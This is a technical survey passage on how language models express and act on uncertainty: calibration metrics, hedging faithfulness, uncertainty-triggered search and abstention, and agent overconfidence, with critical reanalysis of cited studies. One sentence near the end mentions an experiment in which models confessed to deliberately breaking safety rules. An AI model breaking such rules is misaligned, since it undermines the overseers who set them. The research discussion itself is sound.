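### When the two targets teach different sentences

Training for correctness and training for consistency teach a model much the same phrases when its answers are consistent on questions it gets right and vary on questions it gets wrong. The two methods differ most on self-consistent errors, where the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

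The next table shows what three of the methods would teach the model for the same ten samples. The entries for uncertainty distillation use assumed accuracies of 85% for answers given in all ten samples, 70% for those given in nine, 30% for those in four and 5% for those in one.

| Ten sampled answers | Yang and colleagues | Uncertainty distillation | FUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer ten times | "I'm absolutely certain that" and the right answer | Right answer, "very high confidence" | Right answer, "certain" |
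| The same wrong answer ten times | An apology | Wrong answer, "very high confidence" | Wrong answer, "certain" |
| The right answer once, the same wrong answer nine times | "I'm really not sure about this, but" and the right answer | Wrong answer, "high confidence"; right answer, "very low confidence" | Wrong answer, "very likely"; right answer, "impossible" |
| The right answer four times, six different wrong answers | A hedged opening and the right answer | Right answer, "low confidence"; wrong answers, "very low confidence" | Right answer, "somewhat doubtful"; wrong answers, "impossible" |

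Uncertainty distillation uses reference answers only to learn the model's average accuracy at each level of agreement, so it assigns the same phrase to any answer that the model always gives, whether right or wrong. Yang and colleagues' method grades each question separately, so it is the only one of the three that teaches the model to refuse in the second row. In the third row, their method and FUT teach the model to say nearly opposite things.

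A model can learn to refuse in the second row only if something in the question or the model's activations distinguishes these errors from knowledge. Some evidence suggests that it can learn this. Tan and colleagues' probes detected many self-consistent errors on familiar datasets. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training strengthened a signal already present in the pretrained model, and that this lowered the model's stated confidence on wrong answers without harming its reasoning. But the poor transfer from TriviaQA to MMLU suggests that some of what a model learns from graded questions may be specific to those questions.

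Training for consistency avoids that dependence on grading, but it can make a model worse at warning about errors. Llama was more faithful when trained with RLMF than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but its internal confidence predicted correctness less well, with a Brier score of 0.26 instead of 0.20 (lower is better). For Qwen, RLMF gave the better Brier score, 0.19 compared with 0.26.

Correctness is the better training target for a user deciding whether to rely on an answer, if there are enough graded questions. Without them, consistency is the only target available, and "I usually give this answer" would describe the model's state more accurately than "It is certain".

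## Using the state to decide whether to answer, search or check

A knowledge state can determine what a system does next as well as how it words an answer. Suppose a model's best guess is that a company launched in 1998, and its state is "I am not sure". The system has six main options:

| Action | When it helps | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | The answer is very likely right | An error reaches the user with no warning |
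| Answer with a hedge | The user can check the answer | The user's time |
| Abstain | A wrong answer does more harm than no answer | Some right answers are lost |
| Search | The model lacks a fact that some document contains | Time and money, and a misleading passage can replace a right answer |
| Ask a stronger model | The stronger model is much more likely to be right | A more expensive call |
| Re-examine a reasoning step | The model has the facts but made a mistake in using them | More tokens, and a recheck can spoil a right answer |

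A low confidence score isn't enough to choose between answering, searching and checking. Lin and colleagues match the action to the cause of the uncertainty. If two companies share a name, the system should ask which one the user means, because a search can't settle that. If the model lacks the fact, a search or a stronger model may supply it. If two search results disagree, the system should check another source. All three cases could produce the same semantic entropy.

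### Numbers for software, words for the model

When software chooses whether to answer, search or check, it can use the score directly. A program that searches whenever agreement is below 0.7 needs only one comparison, and converting the score into "I am not sure" first would discard information. Leaving the comparison to the model is also less reliable, since the small models in Moon's tests barely changed their behavior when the prompt stated a different cut-off.

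Stating uncertainty in words is more useful when the model chooses the next action. For example, writing "I'm not sure of the year" can make an agent more likely to search.

Putting the state into words also helps when later text has to reflect it. A model writing a report from its own notes will probably treat "launched in 1998" as a fact, while "launched in 1998 (unconfirmed)" gives it a reason to hedge or check. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent with a memory can save a guess and later present it as a fact, unless it also stores its confidence.

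### Does a doubt have to be written down?

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that any internal assessment a model has of whether its reasoning is on track is "informationally inert" because it isn't part of the text that the model continues. Once the model writes "Wait, is that correct?", everything it writes afterwards can depend on that doubt. They call putting the doubt into words epistemic verbalization.

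An assessment that a model never writes down can still affect its later text, so the claim is wrong if taken literally. To compute the next token, a transformer (the standard design for language models) uses stored activations from every earlier position as well as the latest word. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models form a representation of their confidence while answering, before they are asked for a rating, and retrieve it later when they have to state one.

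Writing a doubt down could still help by changing what the model computes next. Activations from a late layer are available only to later layers at the following positions, whereas a written word goes through every layer. Words also remain available when activations are lost, such as when a different model takes over the task or software summarizes a long conversation.

Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that writing out a doubt can help a model correct its mistakes. They took wrong solutions to competition maths problems, written by two Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They cut each solution off partway through, inserted a short doubt such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right", and let the model continue. Around 15% of the solutions then reached the right answer. When they cut solutions off at 90% of their length and inserted nothing, almost none did.

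But the researchers added these doubts themselves, and only to solutions they knew were wrong. The result shows that a written doubt can change the outcome, but not that the model had its own assessment. Inserting a neutral sentence instead would show how much of the effect depends on doubt, and inserting doubts into correct solutions would show how often they make those solutions wrong.

Blocking nine words that express doubt, including "wait" and "perhaps", lowered the scores of two DeepSeek reasoning models by around 10%, although the models sometimes switched to phrases such as "hold on".

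Fine-tuning models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written without doubts, seemed to have a larger effect. A 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem maths competition, fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. However, 80.0% was the original model's best score across three sampling settings, and its score at temperature zero was 50.0%. If the researchers tested the fine-tuned model at temperature zero, as they did in a related experiment, the like-for-like drop is two problems.

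The paper also proves that occasional doubts are enough to remove a model's uncertainty about the answer, but the proof assumes that every doubt reduces this uncertainty by some minimum amount. The paper defines uncertainty by the model's own predictions, so it could disappear even if the model settles on a wrong answer.

When four reasoning models expressed doubt without having found an explicit error, they were on a wrong path an average of only 24.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues argue that a noisy signal is still better than none, since many errors produce no visible contradiction. At this rate, though, rechecking improves accuracy only if it is at least 3.1 times as likely to fix a wrong path as to spoil a right one.

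### Deciding before the model answers

A system can save more computation by deciding what to do before the model writes anything. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen and Varoquaux, 2025) describes a three-step method for computing a score from the question alone.

1. Add a prompt that asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately, "Yes" or "No".
2. Compute the probability of "Yes" from the activations at every layer, for each token after the question.
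3. Take a weighted average of these probabilities, with the most weight on the last layer and the last token.

The score needs no training and only one pass through the model. On TriviaQA, its AUROC for predicting whether the model would answer correctly was 0.562 for Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters), 0.678 for Llama-3.1 (8 billion) and 0.691 for Qwen2.5 (14 billion).

Chen and Varoquaux then tested two uses of Phi's score on TriviaQA. In one test, Phi answered alone when its score was above a cut-off and otherwise received web search results supplied with the dataset. In the other, it passed low-scoring questions to Llama. In both tests, the system could skip some searches or calls to Llama without losing accuracy over a range of cut-offs. Skipping more than that reduced accuracy.

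Phi is an odd choice for this demonstration because the score works worst on it. Its AUROC of 0.562 is close to chance, and a simpler score, based on the probability Phi assigns to the question's wording, reached 0.618. The savings should therefore be compared with those from skipping the same number of searches at random. Training seems to help. Xue and colleagues' trained predictors, which also use only the question, reached 0.80 for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, although the two studies used different versions of the model and different definitions of a right answer.

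Whether to pass a question on also depends on how likely the stronger model is to be right. Lin and colleagues describe a rule from earlier research under which a model defers when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If the small model has a 30% chance of being right and the large one has 35%, passing the question on gains little, even though the small model is very uncertain. It gains much more if the chances are 60% and 95%.

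### FAITH's search step

FAITH runs a search for every question, whatever the state. After the model answers, software retrieves the three most relevant passages from Wikipedia. Another fine-tuned model then takes the question, the state, the first answer and the passages, and writes the final answer. The state may influence how this model uses the passages.

Dong and colleagues report that 87% of the TriviaQA answers changed in this step went from wrong to right. More answers improved than worsened on every dataset except SciQ. There, the search step lowered Mistral's precision from 83.68% to 81.42%, while Llama's rose slightly, from 80.29% to 80.61%. The researchers suggest that the retrieved passages may have been poor.

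Even on TriviaQA, the search step raised precision by only 1.2 percentage points for Llama and 0.2 for Mistral. But precision excludes questions that the original model never got right, so it does not count any gain from a search that supplies a fact the model lacked completely.

Mistral's lower precision on SciQ means that, on questions within the model's knowledge, the step made more right answers wrong than it corrected wrong ones. Using the estimated state could prevent some of these errors. One test would be to skip the search whenever the estimator predicts "Have knowledge and honesty", which would also save computation.

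### Answering again when samples disagree

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement to trigger a second attempt. The study gave 130 prompts to each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). The prompts included maths word problems, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and instructions with strict formatting rules. Each model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the most common answer counted as its reply.

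All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 cases, and 9.5% of those replies were wrong. In the other 99 cases, 61.6% of the replies were wrong. The researchers then tried to repair the answers by asking the model to answer again with step-by-step reasoning.

| When to repair | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80.6% | Not stated |
| Only when the samples disagree | 92.3% | 737,865 |
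| Always | 100% | 951,624 |

These accuracies are exactly what one would get by counting every repaired answer as right. The models made 101 errors, 61 of them in cases where the samples disagreed. Fixing those 61 leaves 40 errors in 520 cases, or 92.3% accuracy. It is hard to believe that GPT-4o-mini got every repaired answer right when it initially got only 60% of its MMLU questions right. The experiment is better evidence that checking for disagreement finds about 60% of errors than that the repair works.

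The token saving is also less useful than it looks. Repairing only when samples disagree avoids 81% of the repairs but saves 22% of the tokens, presumably because both policies start with five samples per prompt. If so, and if each repair used about the same number of tokens, the samples used about 690,000 tokens and repairing every answer used about 260,000. Skipping the samples and always asking for step-by-step reasoning would then use fewer tokens. Arana and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the benefit of this reasoning from the benefit of choosing when to use it.

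### Searching always, never or only when unsure

To see when a state is worth using, suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. The state is "I know this" for 600 of them, and the model would get 540 of those right without searching. The state is "I am not sure" for the other 400, and the model would get 160 of those right without searching. A search corrects 60% of wrong answers but makes 5% of right answers wrong. Each search costs 5 cents, and each wrong answer costs the user a dollar.

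| When to search | Searches | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 300 | $300 |
| Always | 1,000 | 155 | $205 |
| Only when "not sure" | 400 | 164 | $184 |

In the "not sure" state, searching corrects 144 wrong answers and makes 8 correct answers wrong. In the "I know this" state, it corrects 36 and makes 27 wrong, so 600 searches remove a net total of only nine errors. Searching only when unsure is the best policy if preventing one wrong answer is worth between about 3 and 67 searches. Below that range it is better never to search, and above it, to search every time.

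For a single answer with probability p of being right, a search is worthwhile when

(0.6 × (1 − p) − 0.05 × p) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a search

With these prices, the system should search when p is below about 0.85. Even a free search would do more harm than good when p is above 0.92. The search cut-off depends on how often a search helps, so it will generally differ from the cost-based cut-off for abstention. If the system can also abstain after a search, the designer should choose both cut-offs together, because most of the questions sent to search are hard.

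The state also has to be accurate and cheap to compute. If it were unrelated to correctness, using it would be like choosing 400 questions to search at random, which would leave 242 wrong answers and cost $262 in total, more than always searching. Even the accurate state saves only $21 over always searching, so it is worth using only if computing it costs less than 2.1 cents per question. Several extra samples could easily cost more than that, but a probe or a state estimator probably wouldn't. The policy also leaves 60 wrong answers in the "I know this" state, some of which a search would have fixed.

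### Agents that take many steps

An agent has to decide whether to intervene at every step, rather than once per question. Lin and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. At each step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and its estimated probability of completing the whole task. A planner built into the simulation measured the distance to the goal, and any action that increased this distance counted as an error.

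| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Stated confidence in that action | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Agent later regained the lost ground | 60% | 63% |
| Task succeeded after an error | 10% | 8% |

The agents were confident when they made their first error, so a rule that checks an action only when stated confidence is low would usually have missed it. Most agents later got back to where they had been before the error, but few completed the task. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents spent undoing the damage.

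The agents' predictions for the whole task were no better as a trigger. Over the last ten steps, the stated probability of success was 42 percentage points too high for Qwen and 83 points too high for Llama. The step number alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the stated probabilities. A step counter would have given a better warning, but it would have come late.

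Larger models can be overconfident too. On HotpotQA, where an agent answers a question by looking up a few articles, Gemini 3.1 Pro overestimated its chance of success at every step. It answered more questions correctly than an older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but its confidence was less well calibrated.

Even an accurate estimate of risk may not show whether to intervene. Suppose two agents each have a 70% chance of failing. One has misunderstood the request, and asking the user a question would clear that up. The other has deleted a file it needed, which the user can't restore by answering a question. Lin and colleagues recommend estimating the intervention advantage, which is the expected result of intervening now minus the expected result of carrying on. It is high for the first agent and close to zero for the second, although both could truthfully report "I am not sure this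 will work". Researchers don't yet have standard methods or benchmarks for estimating it.

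## Testing whether the states track correct answers

In the previous section's search example, we assumed that answers in the state "I know this" were right 90% of the time and answers in the state "I am not sure" 40% of the time. For a real system, somebody has to measure these rates on questions with reference answers.

### A test procedure

The test needs three sets of graded questions: a tuning set, a test set on the same subject, and a test set on a new subject.

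1. Use the tuning set to choose the cut-offs and the phrase for each state. Then freeze them, along with the prompt, the temperature and the number of samples.
2. Run the system on the first test set and sort its replies by state.
3. Force an answer to every question in the "I don't know" state, for example by asking for a best guess.
4. Grade everything, including the forced answers, and count the right and wrong answers in each state.
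5. Take the wrong answers in the top state and sample those questions again, to see how often the model repeats the same mistake.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the new subject without changing anything.

The test questions must be different from the tuning questions, because a cut-off chosen on the tuning questions will partly fit their noise. Accuracy is also hard to measure for a state that contains few answers. If a state contains 100 answers and its true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, so a measured accuracy of 73% or 87% would not be surprising.

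To find out how many correct answers a model withholds by refusing, a tester needs its answers to the refused questions. A model that refuses 300 questions may have avoided nearly 300 mistakes, or it may have withheld 120 correct answers. If software adds the refusal after the model has answered, the tester only has to grade the existing answer. If the model was trained to refuse, the tester has to prompt it again for an answer, which may differ from the one it would have given before that training.

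### Calibration error, discrimination and faithfulness

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far expressed confidence is from accuracy. The tester divides N answers into groups and computes

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

For numerical scores, the groups are usually ranges such as 0.8 to 0.9. For verbal states, each state is a group.

When a model expresses its confidence in a phrase instead of a percentage, researchers have to assign the phrase a number. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) assigns 1 to "very certain", 0.8 to "fairly certain", 0.6 to "moderately certain", 0.4 to "somewhat certain", 0.2 to "not certain" and 0 to "very uncertain". If "fairly certain" answers are right 70% of the time, their error is 10 points on this scale, but it would be zero if the phrase were assigned 0.7. A researcher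 could even assign each phrase its measured accuracy on the tuning set, and the ECE would then be close to zero whatever the phrases mean to readers. For a system that people will use, the numbers should come from surveys of how readers interpret the phrases.

AUROC, the measure of discrimination, avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the states. The tester compares every right answer with every wrong one. A pair scores 1 if the right answer is in the higher state, 0.5 if both are in the same state and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average of these scores.

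Faithfulness has a separate measure, which comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). For one reply,

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Another language model estimates a claim's decisiveness, which is how probable its wording makes it sound. Confidence again comes from further sampled answers. If six of ten samples agree with a claim and its wording suggests a 90% probability, its faithfulness is 0.7.

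Most models are usually confident and usually sound it, so a plain average would make them look more faithful than they are. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this by averaging faithfulness within each range of confidence, then weighting the ranges equally. It does not take into account whether the answers are right.

Yona and colleagues interpret a cMFG of 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence, but such a model can score higher. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over the whole scale. But if a model worded every answer as a coin toss, its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by only 0.25 on average, and it would score 0.75. A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which *MetaFaith* also uses, does not reward a constant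 tone, so testers should report it alongside cMFG.

A revised version, cMFG*, averages only over the range of confidence that a model uses. This makes the estimate more stable but moves the reference point. A model whose confidence runs from 0.6 to 1 would score 0.8 by always sounding certain. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports a cMFG* of 0.91 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition maths problems. The model's average decisiveness was 0.97 and its average confidence was 0.94, so it might have scored about as well by always sounding certain.

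The cMFG* score also depends on the method of estimating confidence. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, Gani and colleagues got an average of 0.78 from token probabilities, 0.77 from a method that also uses internal activations, and 0.66 from repeated sampling.

### One thousand answers in three states

Suppose a system answers 1,000 test questions, including those it would have refused, where it is made to guess. The last column gives the probability that surveyed readers associated with each phrase. All the numbers are invented.

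| State | Answers | Right | Accuracy | What readers understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know this" | 400 | 280 | 70% | 90% |
| "I am not sure" | 300 | 60 | 20% | 50% |
| "I don't know" (forced guess) | 300 | 15 | 5% | 15% |

Pairing each of the 355 right answers with each of the 645 wrong ones gives 228,975 pairs. The right answer is in the higher state in 164,100 pairs, and both answers are in the same state in 52,275, each of which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (164,100 + 26,137.5) / 228,975, or 0.83, which is good for factual questions.

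The words are much worse than the sorting:

ECE = 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.20

A user who takes "I know this" to mean a 90% chance of being correct expects 40 mistakes among those 400 answers and gets 120. The middle state is also misleading, since "I am not sure" suggests an even chance of being correct, and the answer is wrong four times in five.

Changing the words would fix the calibration without changing the model. In the survey that Sileo and Moens reported, the median readings of "likely", "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" are 70%, 20% and 5%. With those phrases the ECE would be zero and the AUROC would still be 0.83. (The two lower phrases would sound odd in front of a best guess, so a designer would have to reword them and survey readers again.)

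The forced guesses support abstaining in this example. Refusing those 300 questions avoids 285 wrong answers and loses 15 right ones. If 40% of the guesses had been right, refusing would have avoided 180 wrong answers and lost 120 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

### The model's own word against its token probabilities

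In 2024, a model's own statement of certainty could be a poor guide to whether its answer was right. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) asked four models questions from Natural Questions and told them to add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer. They also computed a score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and used 20% of the questions to choose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The accuracies below are derived from their results for ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5.

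| Source of the state | State | Share of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own word | Certain | 79% | 47% |
| The model's own word | Uncertain | 21% | 26% |
| Token probabilities | Confident | 36% | 64% |
| Token probabilities | Not confident | 64% | 31% |

"Certain" answers were wrong more often than right. Ni and colleagues mainly measure how often the state matches the grade, meaning that the model was confident and right or unconfident and wrong. States taken from ChatGPT's own words matched the grade 52.5% of the time, and those taken from its token probabilities matched 67.4% of the time.

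A baseline for those figures is to label every answer "uncertain". ChatGPT got 57.7% of the questions wrong, so this label would have matched 57.7% of the time. For all four models, the model's own words did worse than this baseline. Token probabilities beat it by 10 points for ChatGPT but by only about 2 points for Llama 2 and Mistral, the two smaller models.

Averages can hide how weak the link is for individual answers. The rank correlation between ChatGPT's words and its token probabilities was 0.22 for single answers, but 0.95 when the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups and compared the group averages. A user sees one answer at a time, so the lower figure is the relevant one. On multiple-choice questions, Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 for GPT-4 and roughly zero for the original GPT-3.

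### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, so that users or software could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They told each model to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For every hedge that a model used at least ten times on a dataset, counting "no hedge" as one of the options, they computed the average internal confidence of the sentences containing it. They then measured how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

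| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 |

For GPT-5, moving to a different dataset more than doubled the error. A hedge that corresponded to 70% confidence on one subject could easily correspond to 45% or 95% on another. Gemini's small errors are less impressive than they look, because average confidence hardly varied between its hedges. If "probably" and "possibly" both correspond to about 90% confidence, predicting 90% every time will produce small errors, but the choice of hedge carries little information.

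The models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but not for Qwen3-1.7B. This is a reason to use few states when the model chooses its own words, since many models don't reliably maintain finer distinctions.

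The study measures whether hedges follow the model's consistency, so it can't show whether they follow correct answers. It does suggest a link between hedges and accuracy, because for several models, including GPT-5, the same hedge went with higher internal confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. For these models, "probably" reflects more confidence on easy subjects than on hard ones.

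### Why cut-offs fail on new subjects

A change of subject can make a state misleading even when the score works as well as before. Suppose the system with 1,000 answers moves to a harder subject, where the model gets 15% of the questions right instead of 35.5%. If the score sorts answers exactly as it did, the AUROC remains 0.83, and 79% of right answers and 19% of wrong ones still receive "I know this". But the accuracy of "I know this" falls from 70% to 43% because the model now gives many more wrong answers.

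Only grading the system's answers to questions from the new subject can show that the phrase has become too strong. In its output alone, the share of questions in the top state would drop from 40% to 28%, which looks like appropriate caution.

Discrimination can also deteriorate. Agreement, for instance, worked well on TriviaQA but was little better than chance on questions that combine facts from several articles. If AUROC holds up but accuracy in each state falls, a few hundred graded questions are probably enough to set new cut-offs or choose weaker phrases. If AUROC collapses, the system needs a different score, because new cut-offs can't fix one that barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

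Ni and colleagues found that the best cut-off for token probabilities varied greatly between datasets. They tested ChatGPT on two sets of questions about celebrities' families. It was right 58% of the time when asked to name a celebrity's parent, but only 13% when given the parent and asked to name a child. With a cut-off fitted to each set, 39% of the answers about parents and 93% of the answers about children counted as unconfident. The researchers refitted the cut-off for each dataset, so their results don't show how much worse a cut-off fitted to one would do on another. Moon carried a cut-off over to a new dataset, where it did worse than a simple prompt at a threshold of 0.75.

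### Repeated mistakes in the top state

If a model repeats a wrong answer, a system based on agreement will classify it as "I know this", and it even counts as "honesty" under the FAITH labels. cMFG gives the highest score to a reply that sounds certain about it.

Step 5 of the test procedure measures how common these errors are. Suppose the top state contains 120 wrong answers, and the model repeats 90 of them ten times out of ten. Raising the cut-off on agreement can remove at most the other 30. Catching those 90 requires outside information, such as search results.

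Another check is whether a model's confidence in one claim contradicts its confidence in a related one. If a company launched in 1998, it launched in the 1990s, so a model should be at least as confident of the decade as of the year. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports that models had lower confidence on the logically easier question 31% of the time. Common methods of reducing calibration error did not reduce these contradictions. The check needs no reference answers, but it won't catch mistakes that are consistent with each other. For example, a model that is sure of the wrong year will usually be sure of the matching decade too.

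### A tone that doesn't follow the score

Training can change how certain a model sounds without changing its internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of the same model that other researchers had fine-tuned on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level science questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while internal confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The fine-tuned model wrote far more hesitations and self-corrections, but they did not mean that it was less confident. (Both figures are averages over reasoning steps, so they describe the working more than the final answer.)

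The opposite problem, sounding confident without being confident, may have a simple cause in at least one small model. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested Qwen3-4B on 450 short stories, each with a question. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. Asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should reply that it "might" be. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should say "is".

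The model was consistently certain when the story settled the question. When the story left it open, the rate of false certainty depended on the form of the reply:

| Form of the reply | Falsely certain |
|---|---|
| A sentence that can contain a hedge | 14% |
| An answer or "I don't know" | 27% |
| A confidence score from 1 to 5, where only 5 counts as certain | 80% |

The figure for numbers may be too harsh. The prompt asked for a score straight away, without an answer, so a 5 could mean the model was confident nobody could tell. Even without that row, the rate nearly doubled between hedging and abstention. A designer should test the exact form of reply users will see, because a good result with hedges doesn't guarantee a good result with refusals.

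Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for the cause in the model's activations, using a transcoder, a tool that breaks up a layer's computation into many separate features. They found a small group of features that were active in uncertain stories and pushed the model towards words such as "might". Suppressing the top 20 of these features cut correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty had no effect on replies that expressed certainty. They conclude that certainty is the model's default and that uncertainty has to override it.

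Strengthening the 20 uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 falsely certain sentences and turned 30 of 82 false answers into "I don't know", but it changed only 1 of 241 false scores. The test included only replies already known to be wrong, so the results don't show how many properly certain replies the change would have spoiled. If larger models also work this way, the absence of a hedge is weak evidence that a model knows something, because the override may not have activated.

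### Choosing a phrase for a number the model can see

Some of the mismatch could come from difficulty with the vocabulary alone. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well nine models put probabilities into words by giving them the numbers. Each prompt contained 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. Their calibration score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers. It has a maximum of 1 and falls if the model leaves some phrases unused.

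GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same input. On average, the values experts attach to its phrases were within 8 percentage points of the probabilities it was given. Qwen3-32B scored 0.78, and the other models scored between 0.18 and 0.70. So a strong model can apparently turn a given probability into a suitable phrase, while most small ones need a lookup table.

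For the certainty of the forecast, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. It did not help to state the most probable value and the equivalent sample size in the prompt so that the models didn't have to work them out. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in putting the numbers into words.

The test itself probably explains part of the low score. Even the most spread-out forecasts had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a sensible reader would not call any of them "completely uncertain", but models lost marks for never using that phrase. Under the penalty in the main results, a model that used only three of the seven phrases would score 0.56 even if it ordered them perfectly. When the researchers scored certainty against the variance of the forecast instead of the sample size, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

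A model that succeeds at this task may still be unreliable when it describes its own answers, because it can read the forecast's numbers in the prompt but has to estimate its own chance of being right.

### The case for metacognition

Yona and colleagues argue that even with better scores, models will not eliminate false answers without withholding too many right ones. They find that AUROC for factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with almost perfectly calibrated scores and an AUROC of 0.71 answers 25,000 questions and gets 25% of them wrong. To bring wrong answers down to 5% of all questions, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers.

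The model would answer about 41% of the questions, 36% correctly and 5% wrongly, so roughly one in eight of the remaining answers would still be wrong. At an AUROC of 0.85, meeting the same target would lose about 28% of the right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches 0.95.

The paper describes 0.95 as far above the score of any reported method on questions of this kind. That is too pessimistic for easier datasets, since Cao and colleagues' clustered self-assessment came close to 0.95 on TriviaQA. But the method did less well on Natural Questions, and Yona and colleagues focus mainly on obscure facts, which are harder still.

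Their alternative is metacognition, in which a model is aware of its own uncertainty and acts on it, for example by hedging an answer instead of withholding it. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on cMFG, which they think leaves room for improvement.

One objection is that models may encode more of the truth than current probes can detect, in which case better discrimination is the more valuable goal. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier supports this view, because it recognised some right answers that the model never produced. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact, because probes trained on one dataset often fail on others. They also cite an experiment in which models learned to confess to deliberately breaking safety rules but not to making factual errors.

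The argument for faithful hedging seems sound, but cMFG is a poor way to judge progress towards it. A model could raise its score to 0.75 by sounding half-certain about everything. It could also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, a risk that Yona and colleagues identify. A tester could check for this shortcut with two sets of questions about equally obscure people, one that the model answers consistently and one on which its answers vary. A model that responds to its own uncertainty should hedge mainly on the second set.

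Faithful hedging also leaves repeated mistakes untouched, so even a model with perfect cMFG would need the accuracy test for each state.

### Measurements on recent models

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 are among the most recent general models with a faithfulness score. Liu and colleagues measured both with cMFG* and a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. They kept reasoning to the minimum each model allowed and limited reply length, so the models might behave differently in ordinary use. GPT-5.4's results cover only the choice of phrases for given numbers.

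None of these studies tests the leading models of late 2026, so the range of 0.5 to 0.7 may be out of date. A designer who builds on a newer model will have to rerun the test on that model.
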